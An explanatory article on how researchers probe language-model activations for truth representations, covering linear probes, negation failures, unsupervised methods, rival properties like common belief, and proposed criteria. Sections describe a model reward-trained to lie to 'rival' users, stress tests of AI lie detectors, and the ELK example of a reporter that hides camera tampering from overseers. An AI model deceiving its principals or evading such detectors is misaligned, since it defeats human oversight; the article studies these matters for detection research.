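# What Would Count as a Truth Representation in a Language Model: Tests with Novel, Controversial and Counterintuitive Facts

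## How researchers look for truth inside a language model

A truth representation is an internal state of a language model that marks content as true or false and that the model uses to tell the two apart. Researchers look for one because a model's output is weak evidence of what the model has stored. A model may produce a false sentence because its training left a gap, or because the conversation led it to, even though the right answer could be recovered from its internal activity. Since the early 2020s, a series of studies has found that simple classifiers can tell true sentences from false ones using only this internal activity. The finding is widely accepted, but researchers disagree about what the classifiers detect.

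### From text to activations

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its developers split a very large body of writing into tokens (words or parts of words) and have the program predict each token from the ones before it. They then adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Most developers train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. The collected text ends at some date, called the knowledge cutoff, so the training data doesn't cover later events. The prediction task rewards matching the text whether or not it is true, so a false sentence that people often write can be a good prediction.

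A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

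To study a statement, a researcher feeds the model a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France." and records the activation at the last token, here the full stop, without needing the model to write anything. Researchers use the last token because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at the full stop can therefore depend on the whole sentence, including "France", which comes too late to affect the activation at "Paris".

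The researcher also has to pick a layer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy peaks in the middle layers across all its models and datasets, but the best layer varies with the material. Poulis and colleagues could separate true from false city statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward, but could separate correct from incorrect sums only much deeper in the network.

### Probes, directions and scores

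A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict a label, here "true" or "false". The usual kind is linear:

probability of "true" = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation of the statement, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and w is a list of weights as long as h. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The sigmoid function σ converts that sum into a probability, with a sum of zero giving 0.5. Only the position of h along w affects the answer, so w defines a direction in activation space. When the labels are "true" and "false", researchers call it a truth direction. That name overstates the result, because the procedure only finds a direction that separates the training statements by label.

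There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression adjusts the weights step by step until the probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. The difference-in-means probe skips the fitting and subtracts one average from another:

w = (mean activation of true statements) − (mean activation of false statements)

Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers, and six statements gave the invented values below. The true statements average (3, 2), the false ones (1, 1), and all six together (2, 1.5). The difference-in-means direction is therefore w = (2, 1).

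| Statement | Label | Activation h | w · (h − μ) | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 3) | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | (4, 2) | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| Lusaka is in Zambia | true | (2, 1) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (0, 1) | −4.5 | 0.01 |
| Lima is in Norway | false | (1, 0) | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Lusaka is in Zimbabwe | false | (2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

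With the dividing line at 0.5, the probe classifies four of the six statements correctly. Many studies instead report AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. Three true and three false statements make nine pairs, and the probe orders all but one correctly (it wrongly ranks the Zimbabwe sentence above the Zambia one), so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates true statements from false ones but gives the false ones higher scores.

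If logistic regression runs long enough on these six points, with no penalty on large weights, it instead converges to the direction (2, −1), which puts all six on the correct side. The fitted weight on the second number is negative, even though the true statements have the higher average on that number. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued for difference-in-means because of this kind of tilt. When an unrelated feature overlaps with truth in activation space, logistic regression tilts away from the overlap. It may then classify better while w no longer points along the feature the researcher wanted to find. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, logistic regression was among the most accurate methods and difference-in-means did reasonably well, which fits that account.

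It is also unclear how much of a model's representation of truth a single direction can capture. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small models, finds that truth value is linearly readable but does not fit on a single axis. It also finds that a full probe's advantage over the single axis grows with the share of facts the model cannot produce. The prompt can change the direction too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the resulting directions were almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. A truth direction is therefore specific to a layer, a set of statements and a way of presenting them.

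### Marks and Tegmark's study

By 2023 several groups had trained truth probes, and critics had shown that some of them failed after changes as small as an added "not". Marks and Tegmark responded by restricting their main datasets to statements that were uncontroversial, unambiguous and simple enough for the model to handle. These were 1,496 sentences about which country a city is in, 354 about the meaning of Spanish words, and two sets of 1,980 comparisons each, such as "Fifty-eight is larger than sixty-one". Other datasets contained negated versions of these sentences or pairs of them joined with "and" or "or".

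For each false city sentence, they picked a wrong country at random, weighted by how often that country appeared in the true sentences, so that an ending like "China" would not help predict the label. For the "and" sentences, they made each half true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so that the whole sentence was true half the time. They also kept three rougher collections from other researchers as harder tests. The first version of the paper used Meta's LLaMA-13B, and the 2024 revision used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

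Marks and Tegmark's first evidence was a visual separation between true and false statements. Each activation in LLaMA-13B has 5,120 numbers, which they reduce to two on the paper's interactive page by projecting onto the directions along which the activations vary most. This projection doesn't use the true/false labels, yet true and false statements form separate clusters in most of the simple datasets. They look more mixed in the rougher datasets, probably because the two directions mainly capture differences in topic and phrasing.

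The next test was transfer, in which a probe is trained on one topic and tested on another. In the two larger models, probes trained on the two number sets together scored above 95% on Spanish translations. Wording can't easily explain this, because sentences about which number is larger share almost no vocabulary with sentences about what "nariz" means. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) later checked this by training classifiers on only the letters and words of the sentences, with no language model involved. Within the number sets, these classifiers reached 97% to 99% accuracy, so high probe scores there mean little. On the transfer from numbers to Spanish, they scored 49%, about chance, while the published probes scored 97%, so the transfer result is better evidence than the scores within the number sets.

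Probes also sometimes failed to transfer. A probe trained only on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" sentences was right only 7% of the time in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% of the time in the largest one. The 7% result is far worse than chance, so the probe was labeling most of the second set backwards, as it would if it tracked a feature like "the first number is bigger" rather than truth.

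Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations for such mismatches. The model might have no truth direction, only different features that happen to correlate with truth in each dataset. It might have separate truth directions for different types of statement. Or it might have one truth direction alongside other features that correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. They favoured the last explanation, partly because training on statements together with their opposites generally made probes transfer better. They also argued that without a truth direction, some other feature would have to match truth on all their datasets and steer the model's answers. A feature that tracks whether a statement is widely believed might meet both conditions.

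Testing on tidy sentences also makes the method look better than it is. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions for measuring truthfulness. The probe was 82% accurate on held-out questions from the same set but averaged 54% on other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct did better, at 63%. Training the probe on more than 40 varied datasets raised its accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%. This is some evidence for a shared signal, though a much weaker one than the numbers-to-Spanish result would suggest.

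#### Truth or likely text

The most obvious alternative explanation was that the probes had detected how probable the text was. A model trained to predict tokens must compute how probable each one is, and "France" is a probable token after "The city of Paris is in". To test this explanation, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of nonfactual text, ending each with either the model's most likely token or its 100th most likely. They trained new probes to tell the two endings apart and then applied them to the true and false statements.

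These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and text probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable. The truth probes did much better across the datasets, so they must have been using something beyond the plausibility of the text. The control is good, but it covers only probability as the model itself computes it.

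#### Steering the model's answers

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the information, Marks and Tegmark tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations and checking whether the output changes. Their prompt contained two Spanish translations labeled TRUE and FALSE, then a new translation and the words "This statement is:". They added the truth direction if the new translation was false and subtracted it if it was true, at positions where an earlier experiment had located truth-related information. They scaled the direction so that adding it would move the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

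They measured the change in the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, and divided it by the normal gap between true and false statements. A value of 0 means no change. A value of 1 means that the model labelled false translations TRUE as confidently as it normally does true ones, or labelled true translations FALSE as confidently as it normally does false ones. The table gives their results for difference-in-means directions.

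| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

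A direction computed from sentences about cities thus changed the model's true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary, often by most of the possible amount. In the 13-billion-parameter model, directions found by logistic regression on the same city sentences had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19, although the logistic regression probes classified the translations about as accurately. Classification accuracy alone is evidently a poor guide to whether a direction affects the output.

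The direction in the bottom row, which comes from likely and unlikely text, is a poor truth classifier. Yet in the largest model it pushed false translations toward TRUE more strongly than three of the four truth directions did. It was much weaker at pushing true translations toward FALSE. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the close link between truth and probability in the Spanish set may explain this, but they list the result among the questions they could not answer.

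#### What the study could not separate

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements, they could not distinguish truth from related properties such as being commonly believed or verifiable. An appendix adds being believed by educated people. On their curated datasets, these properties have practically the same labels as truth. For example, it is true that Paris is in France, nearly everyone with an opinion believes it, and any atlas confirms it. A direction that tracked general acceptance would classify the statements about cities just as accurately as one that tracked truth, transfer just as well to translations, and probably flip the model's answers in the steering experiment too. Adding more statements of the same kind would not help distinguish these properties from truth.

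### Facts that pull truth away from its substitutes

What would help is statements on which truth and its substitutes have different labels. Researchers can draw on three sources of them.

A novel fact is one that the model's training data do not state, such as the result of a town election held after the knowledge cutoff. Nobody had written it down or believed it when the developers collected the text, so repetition cannot explain a correct score. However, the model may also have no way to work out the answer. With a calculation, it could in principle do so, even if the training data do not contain the result. One example is "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", from the arithmetic set of Poulis and colleagues. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, correct and incorrect calculations separated well when they had one operation, but became increasingly intermixed with two or three.

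A controversial fact is a claim that identifiable groups of people dispute, whether or not the evidence settles it. For example, the evidence supports the claim that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, but sizeable groups reject it. Whether such a claim is "commonly believed" depends on whose beliefs one counts, so a score that tracks belief could change from group to group even though the claim's truth does not.

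A counterintuitive fact is an established truth that most people wouldn't expect without being taught it, such as that a hammer and a feather fall at the same rate in a vacuum. If a probe trained on ordinary sentences about cities and translations gives that statement a low score, the probe may have been measuring how plausible a statement sounds to someone who hasn't been taught the fact. A high score is evidence that the probe measures truth only to the extent that textbooks hadn't already made the statement familiar.

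Tests with novel, controversial and counterintuitive facts all use the same procedure. Researchers train a probe on ordinary statements, apply it unchanged to the test statements, and check whether its scores track the truth or something that usually accompanies it.

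## Properties that can be mistaken for truth

A rival property is a property other than truth that has the same labels as truth on a given set of statements. A probe can be perfectly accurate on such a set without tracking truth, because nothing in its training depends on what the labels stand for. Logistic regression, for example, picks the weights w that minimize

loss(w) = −Σ [y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

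Here the sum runs over the training statements, y is a statement's label (1 or 0), and p is the probability that the probe gives to label 1. If a researcher renames the labels from "true" to "commonly believed" but leaves every 1 and 0 unchanged, the loss is still the same function of w, so the same weights minimize it. A difference-in-means probe doesn't change either, since it averages over the same two groups of statements.

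The table shows four statements of the kind researchers use for training, followed by three for which the labels do not all agree. The belief labels are rough guesses, and the jar is imaginary.

| Statement | True | Commonly believed | Confirmed by a reference book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Lima is in Peru | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | no |
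| Lima is in Norway | no | no | no |
| A hammer and a feather fall at the same rate in a vacuum | yes | no | yes |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | no | yes | no |
| The sealed jar on this shelf holds 1,204 beans (it does) | yes | no | no |

Three probes trained on the top four statements, one for each column of labels, would be identical. The bottom three statements could show which property the probe tracked. A score that followed truth would have an AUROC of 1 on them, while one that followed common belief would rank the Great Wall statement above both true statements and have an AUROC of 0. A score that followed reference books would have an AUROC of 0.75, counting the tie between the jar and Great Wall statements as half.

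Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that the need for reliable labels makes this problem hard to avoid. Researchers can train only on statements whose truth value they are sure of, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and claims about how a higher minimum wage affects employment. Among the statements that remain, the true ones are mostly also the ones that are commonly believed, easy to verify online, accepted by scientists or socially acceptable to assert. Labeling mistakes can make the problem worse. One of the datasets they used includes the sentence that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. If it is labeled "true", a probe for common belief fits that label better than a probe for truth.

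### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and contains no negation" among the properties a probe might detect instead of truth, and they tested for it directly. They rebuilt an earlier probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, and trained it on activations from each of three layers of Meta's LLaMA 30B. They trained it on sentences about several topics, then tested it on another topic and on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Finally, they expanded the training data to include the original, un-negated sentences on the tested topic and negated sentences on a different topic.

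| Topic tested | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, because it would have been wrong on each one whose original it had classified correctly. The real probes scored between these two figures, so they were tracking neither truth nor simply the truth of the sentence without its "not". However, all three layers were among the last nine of 60, and later studies usually found truth easiest to read in the middle of a network. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about these probes than about what the model represents. Accuracy is also only one of the four criteria that Levinstein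 and Herrmann later proposed for belief-like representations.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such failures with two directions instead of one. They approximate a statement's activation as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for sentences of that topic and form, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones.

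The formula shows what goes wrong when a researcher trains only on affirmative sentences. The average true activation minus the average false one is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative sentences and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative sentences therefore points along t_G + t_P. When it scores negated sentences, the gap between true and false ones is proportional to

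(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P and t_G are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe performs at chance. If t_P is longer, the gap is negative and the probe performs below chance. If the training data contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, t_P cancels out and t_G remains.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from six topics, leaving one topic out each time for testing. In Llama 3 8B, t_G was accurate on both affirmative and negated sentences, while t_P was almost always wrong on negated ones. They found the same structure in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B. A classifier built on t_G was 94% accurate on new topics and 75% accurate on sentences with "and" or "or", which it had not seen in training. In the preprint, the classifier also separated the model's clear lies from its clear truthful replies in role-play scenarios with 95% accuracy, but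 the conference abstract gives 82% for such lies.

The two-direction account is probably still a simplification. After the team removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false sentences about cities, so some features correlate with truth only within a topic. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds, across 16 models, that the directions for "is true" and "is false" are not exact opposites.

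Adding negations to the training data rules out one property that could be mistaken for truth, but it doesn't rule out common belief. Inserting "not" into a sentence like "Paris is in Japan" flips the labels for truth, belief and ease of checking together, so t_G could be a direction for any of the three.

### Searching for truth without labels

If the labels are the problem, a natural idea is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search. It turns each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records an activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the final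 word. A linear probe gives each text a probability of being true, and training minimizes the average over all pairs of

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The left-hand term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. It would also be zero if the probe always output 0.5, so the right-hand term, the confidence loss, penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss does not determine which side is "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment of the labels gave the higher accuracy.

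They argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these conditions. Across five models and ten datasets, their probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. When they put questions with wrong answers before the real question, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall. The method had evidently found something less sensitive to the prompt than the model's output.

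Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on plain sentences and their negations. Their probes reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation, even though the researchers had subtracted the averages.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that the loss can't single out truth at all. Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as "a physician in 1800 would have answered yes" or "the question has an even number of letters". Let the probe output p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Then

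consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

Every way of sorting the questions into two groups has a probe with zero loss. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that adding more laws of probability wouldn't solve the problem. For example, the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

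The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added rival properties to the text and checked what the method learned. In one experiment, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes predicted the added word perfectly.

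A more realistic version introduced a character called Alice, an expert on movie reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict whether the review was positive. This differs from sycophancy, in which a model's answers shift toward a user's opinion, because here the probes' predictions matched Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation, that the probes may have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, such as "positive" and "positive".

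That explanation doesn't work for another of their experiments, in which Alice gave no opinion on the text. Earlier examples in the prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give. But other unsupervised methods still found the correct topic, and a model trained to follow instructions showed no shift toward Alice's answers. Across the experiments, probes trained with labels generally worked well, so the information needed for the right answer was usually in the model's activations.

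Even when a probe of this kind succeeds, other directions can work about as well. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) ran the method repeatedly, each time forcing the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On most datasets, more than 20 directions had similar accuracy. One of the method's creators replied that if all of them sorted statements into the same two groups, the differences between them wouldn't matter for his purposes. That is fair, but 20 directions that tracked different properties would also be expected to agree on easy questions.

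### When the true answer is also the prescribed answer

Labels don't remove the ambiguity either if they come from only one kind of situation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It answers with one of two letters, and the letter that stands for each bit changes from trial to trial. Because the true bit determines the prescribed answer within each kind of trial, labels from only one kind can't distinguish the two.

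Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered falsely on every rival trial, and then trained a linear probe on ally trials only to read the true bit. On rival trials, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

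The 0.006 has another reading. Measured against the true bit, the AUROC is the chance that a random trial with bit 1 scores above a random trial with bit 0. On rival trials, bit 1 means that the prescribed answer is 0, and bit 0 means that it is 1. Measured against the prescribed answer, the AUROC is therefore the chance that a random trial with bit 0 scores above a random trial with bit 1. In every such pair, one trial scores higher or the two tie, and a tie adds half to each side. So the two chances add up to one:

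AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(true bit)

The "truth probe" that scored 0.006 therefore detected the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.994. That the two scores sum to 1 follows from the labels alone and would hold for any model. Jayabahu had to run the experiment to find out whether a probe trained on ally trials would score near 0 or near 1 on rival trials.

Both happened. In two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, probes trained on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969. In a version of the game without the letters, Jayabahu simply told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, and trained two probes on ally trials, each with a different wording of that instruction. Both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

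The study is less informative about truth than its title suggests. The secret bit appears in the prompt, so the successful probe may have read a stored copy of the input rather than anything the model had judged to be true. That probe also had about twice as many training examples (700 against roughly 350), including labeled examples of deception, and Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal amounts. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on both kinds of trial were at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely. But no model that Jayabahu tested deceived rivals reliably in that version, so the most striking result comes only from trials where the bit was in the prompt. Steering the reward-trained Gemma by adding the successful probe's direction to its activations made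 at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

### Spurious correlations in lie detectors

The game's rival to truth is artificial, but such rivals also occur naturally in the training sets of published lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) asked three models to answer factual questions as themselves and as characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Several existing probes seemed to detect that the characters' answers were false. But the false answers all followed a character prompt and the true ones an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could separate them by detecting which prompt came before. When the researchers put both the true and the false answers after the character prompt, the AUROC of a probe based on asking the model "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328 on Llama 3.3 70B.

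To find out what the probes were tracking, the team built three tests, each of which reverses the usual link between truth and a rival:

- **Likelihood:** the prompt includes a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers and examples that follow it, so the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, for example that 7 × 6 = 13.
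- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A probe that followed the rival instead of truth would score near 0.

| What the probe was trained on | True and false answers under the same character | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
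| True and false sentences about cities and Spanish words | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same sentences as replies in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Pairs of truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The team's new training set | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe in the top row is the kind that Marks and Tegmark and Bürger and colleagues trained, with negated sentences in the training data. Its score of 0.982 on likelihood agrees with Marks and Tegmark's finding that their probes detected more than probable text. Its score of 0.070 on compliance means that it almost always ranked an incorrect answer in the required brackets above a correct answer in the wrong brackets. It is odd that training on sentences about cities produced a probe that tracks compliance.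 The team hypothesizes that because developers train models to be honest, a false statement also registers as a breach of the rules.

They train the new probe on the chat sentences, a third topic (the symbols of chemical elements), and questions for which the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. The training set includes both possible answers to each of these questions, labeled by factual correctness, so the true answer is now the less likely one and the one that disobeys the prompt. Perfect scores on those two tests are therefore unsurprising, as the team says. The score of 0.976 on the other test is better evidence, because the training set had no examples with flat-earthers or medieval physicians.

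It is still unclear whether this probe tracks truth. The team kept only the questions that the model answered correctly as the ordinary assistant, so truth and "what the assistant would normally say" have the same labels throughout the character tests. There are also signs of rival properties that nobody has identified yet. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three rival tests but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt.

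### What a human would conclude

In each of these cases, researchers could in principle collect statements on which truth and the rival property have different labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a rival for which this may be impossible. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the predicted video looks normal. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must take the tampering into account. The researchers want to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

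People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. The two give the same answer wherever people can tell what happened, so they have the same loss on correctly labeled data. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake. The two reporters differ when a person could not notice the tampering, which is when an honest answer matters most.

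Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to collect better data. One is to have a person run the vault, try to fool other people and then say what really happened. This rules out a reporter that imitates the people watching, but not one that draws the best possible conclusions from everything humans understand. Another is to have AI assistants teach the labelers more. A reporter could then imitate the better-informed labelers, and would still fail on tampering that relied on something they had not learned.

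Changing the training objective has a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could also earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Asking a language model whether it is being honest doesn't help either. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates, a model that answers with whatever the questioner is likely to believe can say yes.

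These arguments concern the worst case: Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible way a training method could fail, and don't claim that a human simulator is the more likely result. The danger is also narrower for a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum and can't work out what a person would conclude. It could find a human simulator only if the model already computed that conclusion. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to do something like this, because keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps predict what they write. This is reasonable, but their experiments with Alice don't establish it.

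Some of the statements that distinguish truth from simpler properties don't distinguish it from what a well-informed person would conclude. A physicist knows that a hammer and a feather fall together in a vacuum, so a probe that tracked the physicist's judgment would classify that sentence correctly. To separate the two, researchers need statements that the physicist would get wrong or could not decide, and an independent way to find out whether those statements are true.

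## Criteria a truth representation should meet

Researchers need to decide what counts as a truth representation before they can test for one. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe it as an internal tag on a sentence, which can also record a degree of confidence. They propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as the four criteria for such a tag. A tag can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

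The criteria concern internal states because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work poorly on a language model. An economist can offer a person a bet or pay them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't collect the winnings, and the prospect of money may not motivate it. However, researchers can read and edit every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain.

### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

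Accuracy means that the tags are mostly right on statements that researchers expect the model to have true beliefs about. Herrmann and Levinstein think it is worth attributing beliefs to a model only if those beliefs help explain why it performs well. If the tags were mostly wrong and this didn't affect performance, something else would have to explain the model's success.

Herrmann and Levinstein choose accuracy over reasonableness as a criterion, partly because accuracy is easier to test. Anyone can check whether Lima is in Peru, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the good text on the internet. They also argue that true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones. Accuracy may still seem too strict, because people who have read only bad sources can hold false beliefs through no fault of their own, and developers choose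 everything that a model is trained on. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that requiring reasonable beliefs might be more appealing as philosophy, and they allow that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on curated or synthetic text.

An accuracy test needs statements whose truth value researchers know and the model has had a fair chance to learn. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with statements about whether it is raining rather than about monetary policy. They therefore exclude disputed claims, such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", and predictions, such as that artificial intelligence will surpass human intelligence within a decade. They are interested in how models represent these claims, but can't use them to check whether a truth representation is accurate.

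The exclusion is broader than necessary, and it leaves mostly statements for which truth and wide acceptance coincide. Some disputed claims have a known truth value because the evidence settles them. A claim about who won an election held after the model's knowledge cutoff also has a known truth value once officials have counted the votes, but the model had no chance to learn the answer, so a wrong tag isn't evidence that the tag works badly.

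Truth tags are coherent if they are consistent with one another. If "Paris is in France" gets a high probability, its negation should get a low one. Two sentences that describe the same scene, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same tag. The tag for a combined claim, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", should be consistent with the tags for its parts. Theories of rational belief require this kind of consistency. It also matters in practice, because if two wordings of a claim get very different tags, it is unclear what the model believes. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

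Uniformity means that one way of reading the tag works across subjects. A tag whose direction pointed toward "true" for cities and toward "false" for sums would fail this criterion. Uniformity matters because researchers want to read the tag in areas where they have no labels. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's finding that affirmative and negated city sentences have different directions. They would accept a more elaborate method, such as one that reads complex sentences at later layers, if it worked across subjects. Researchers would have to fix the rule for choosing layers in advance, because a method that could pick a new layer and direction for every topic would fit almost any labels.

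Use means that the model relies on the tag when it produces its output. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined examples, a model has to advise someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. The criterion is hard to test in general because the output depends on the model's aims as well as its beliefs. A model that aims to deceive would also do better with true beliefs, but it would give very different answers from a model that aims to inform.

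A state can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The top row of the table describes the LLaMA 30B probes that failed on negations, and the other rows are invented.

| State | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts ordinary sentences correctly, but not sentences with "not" | accuracy on ordinary sentences | coherence |
| Marks whatever a consistent encyclopedia from 1800 would have stated | coherence | accuracy on later discoveries |
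| Marks cities and sums in unrelated directions, and the model relies on both | use | uniformity |
| Marks every subject correctly in one direction that no later layer reads | accuracy, coherence, uniformity | use |

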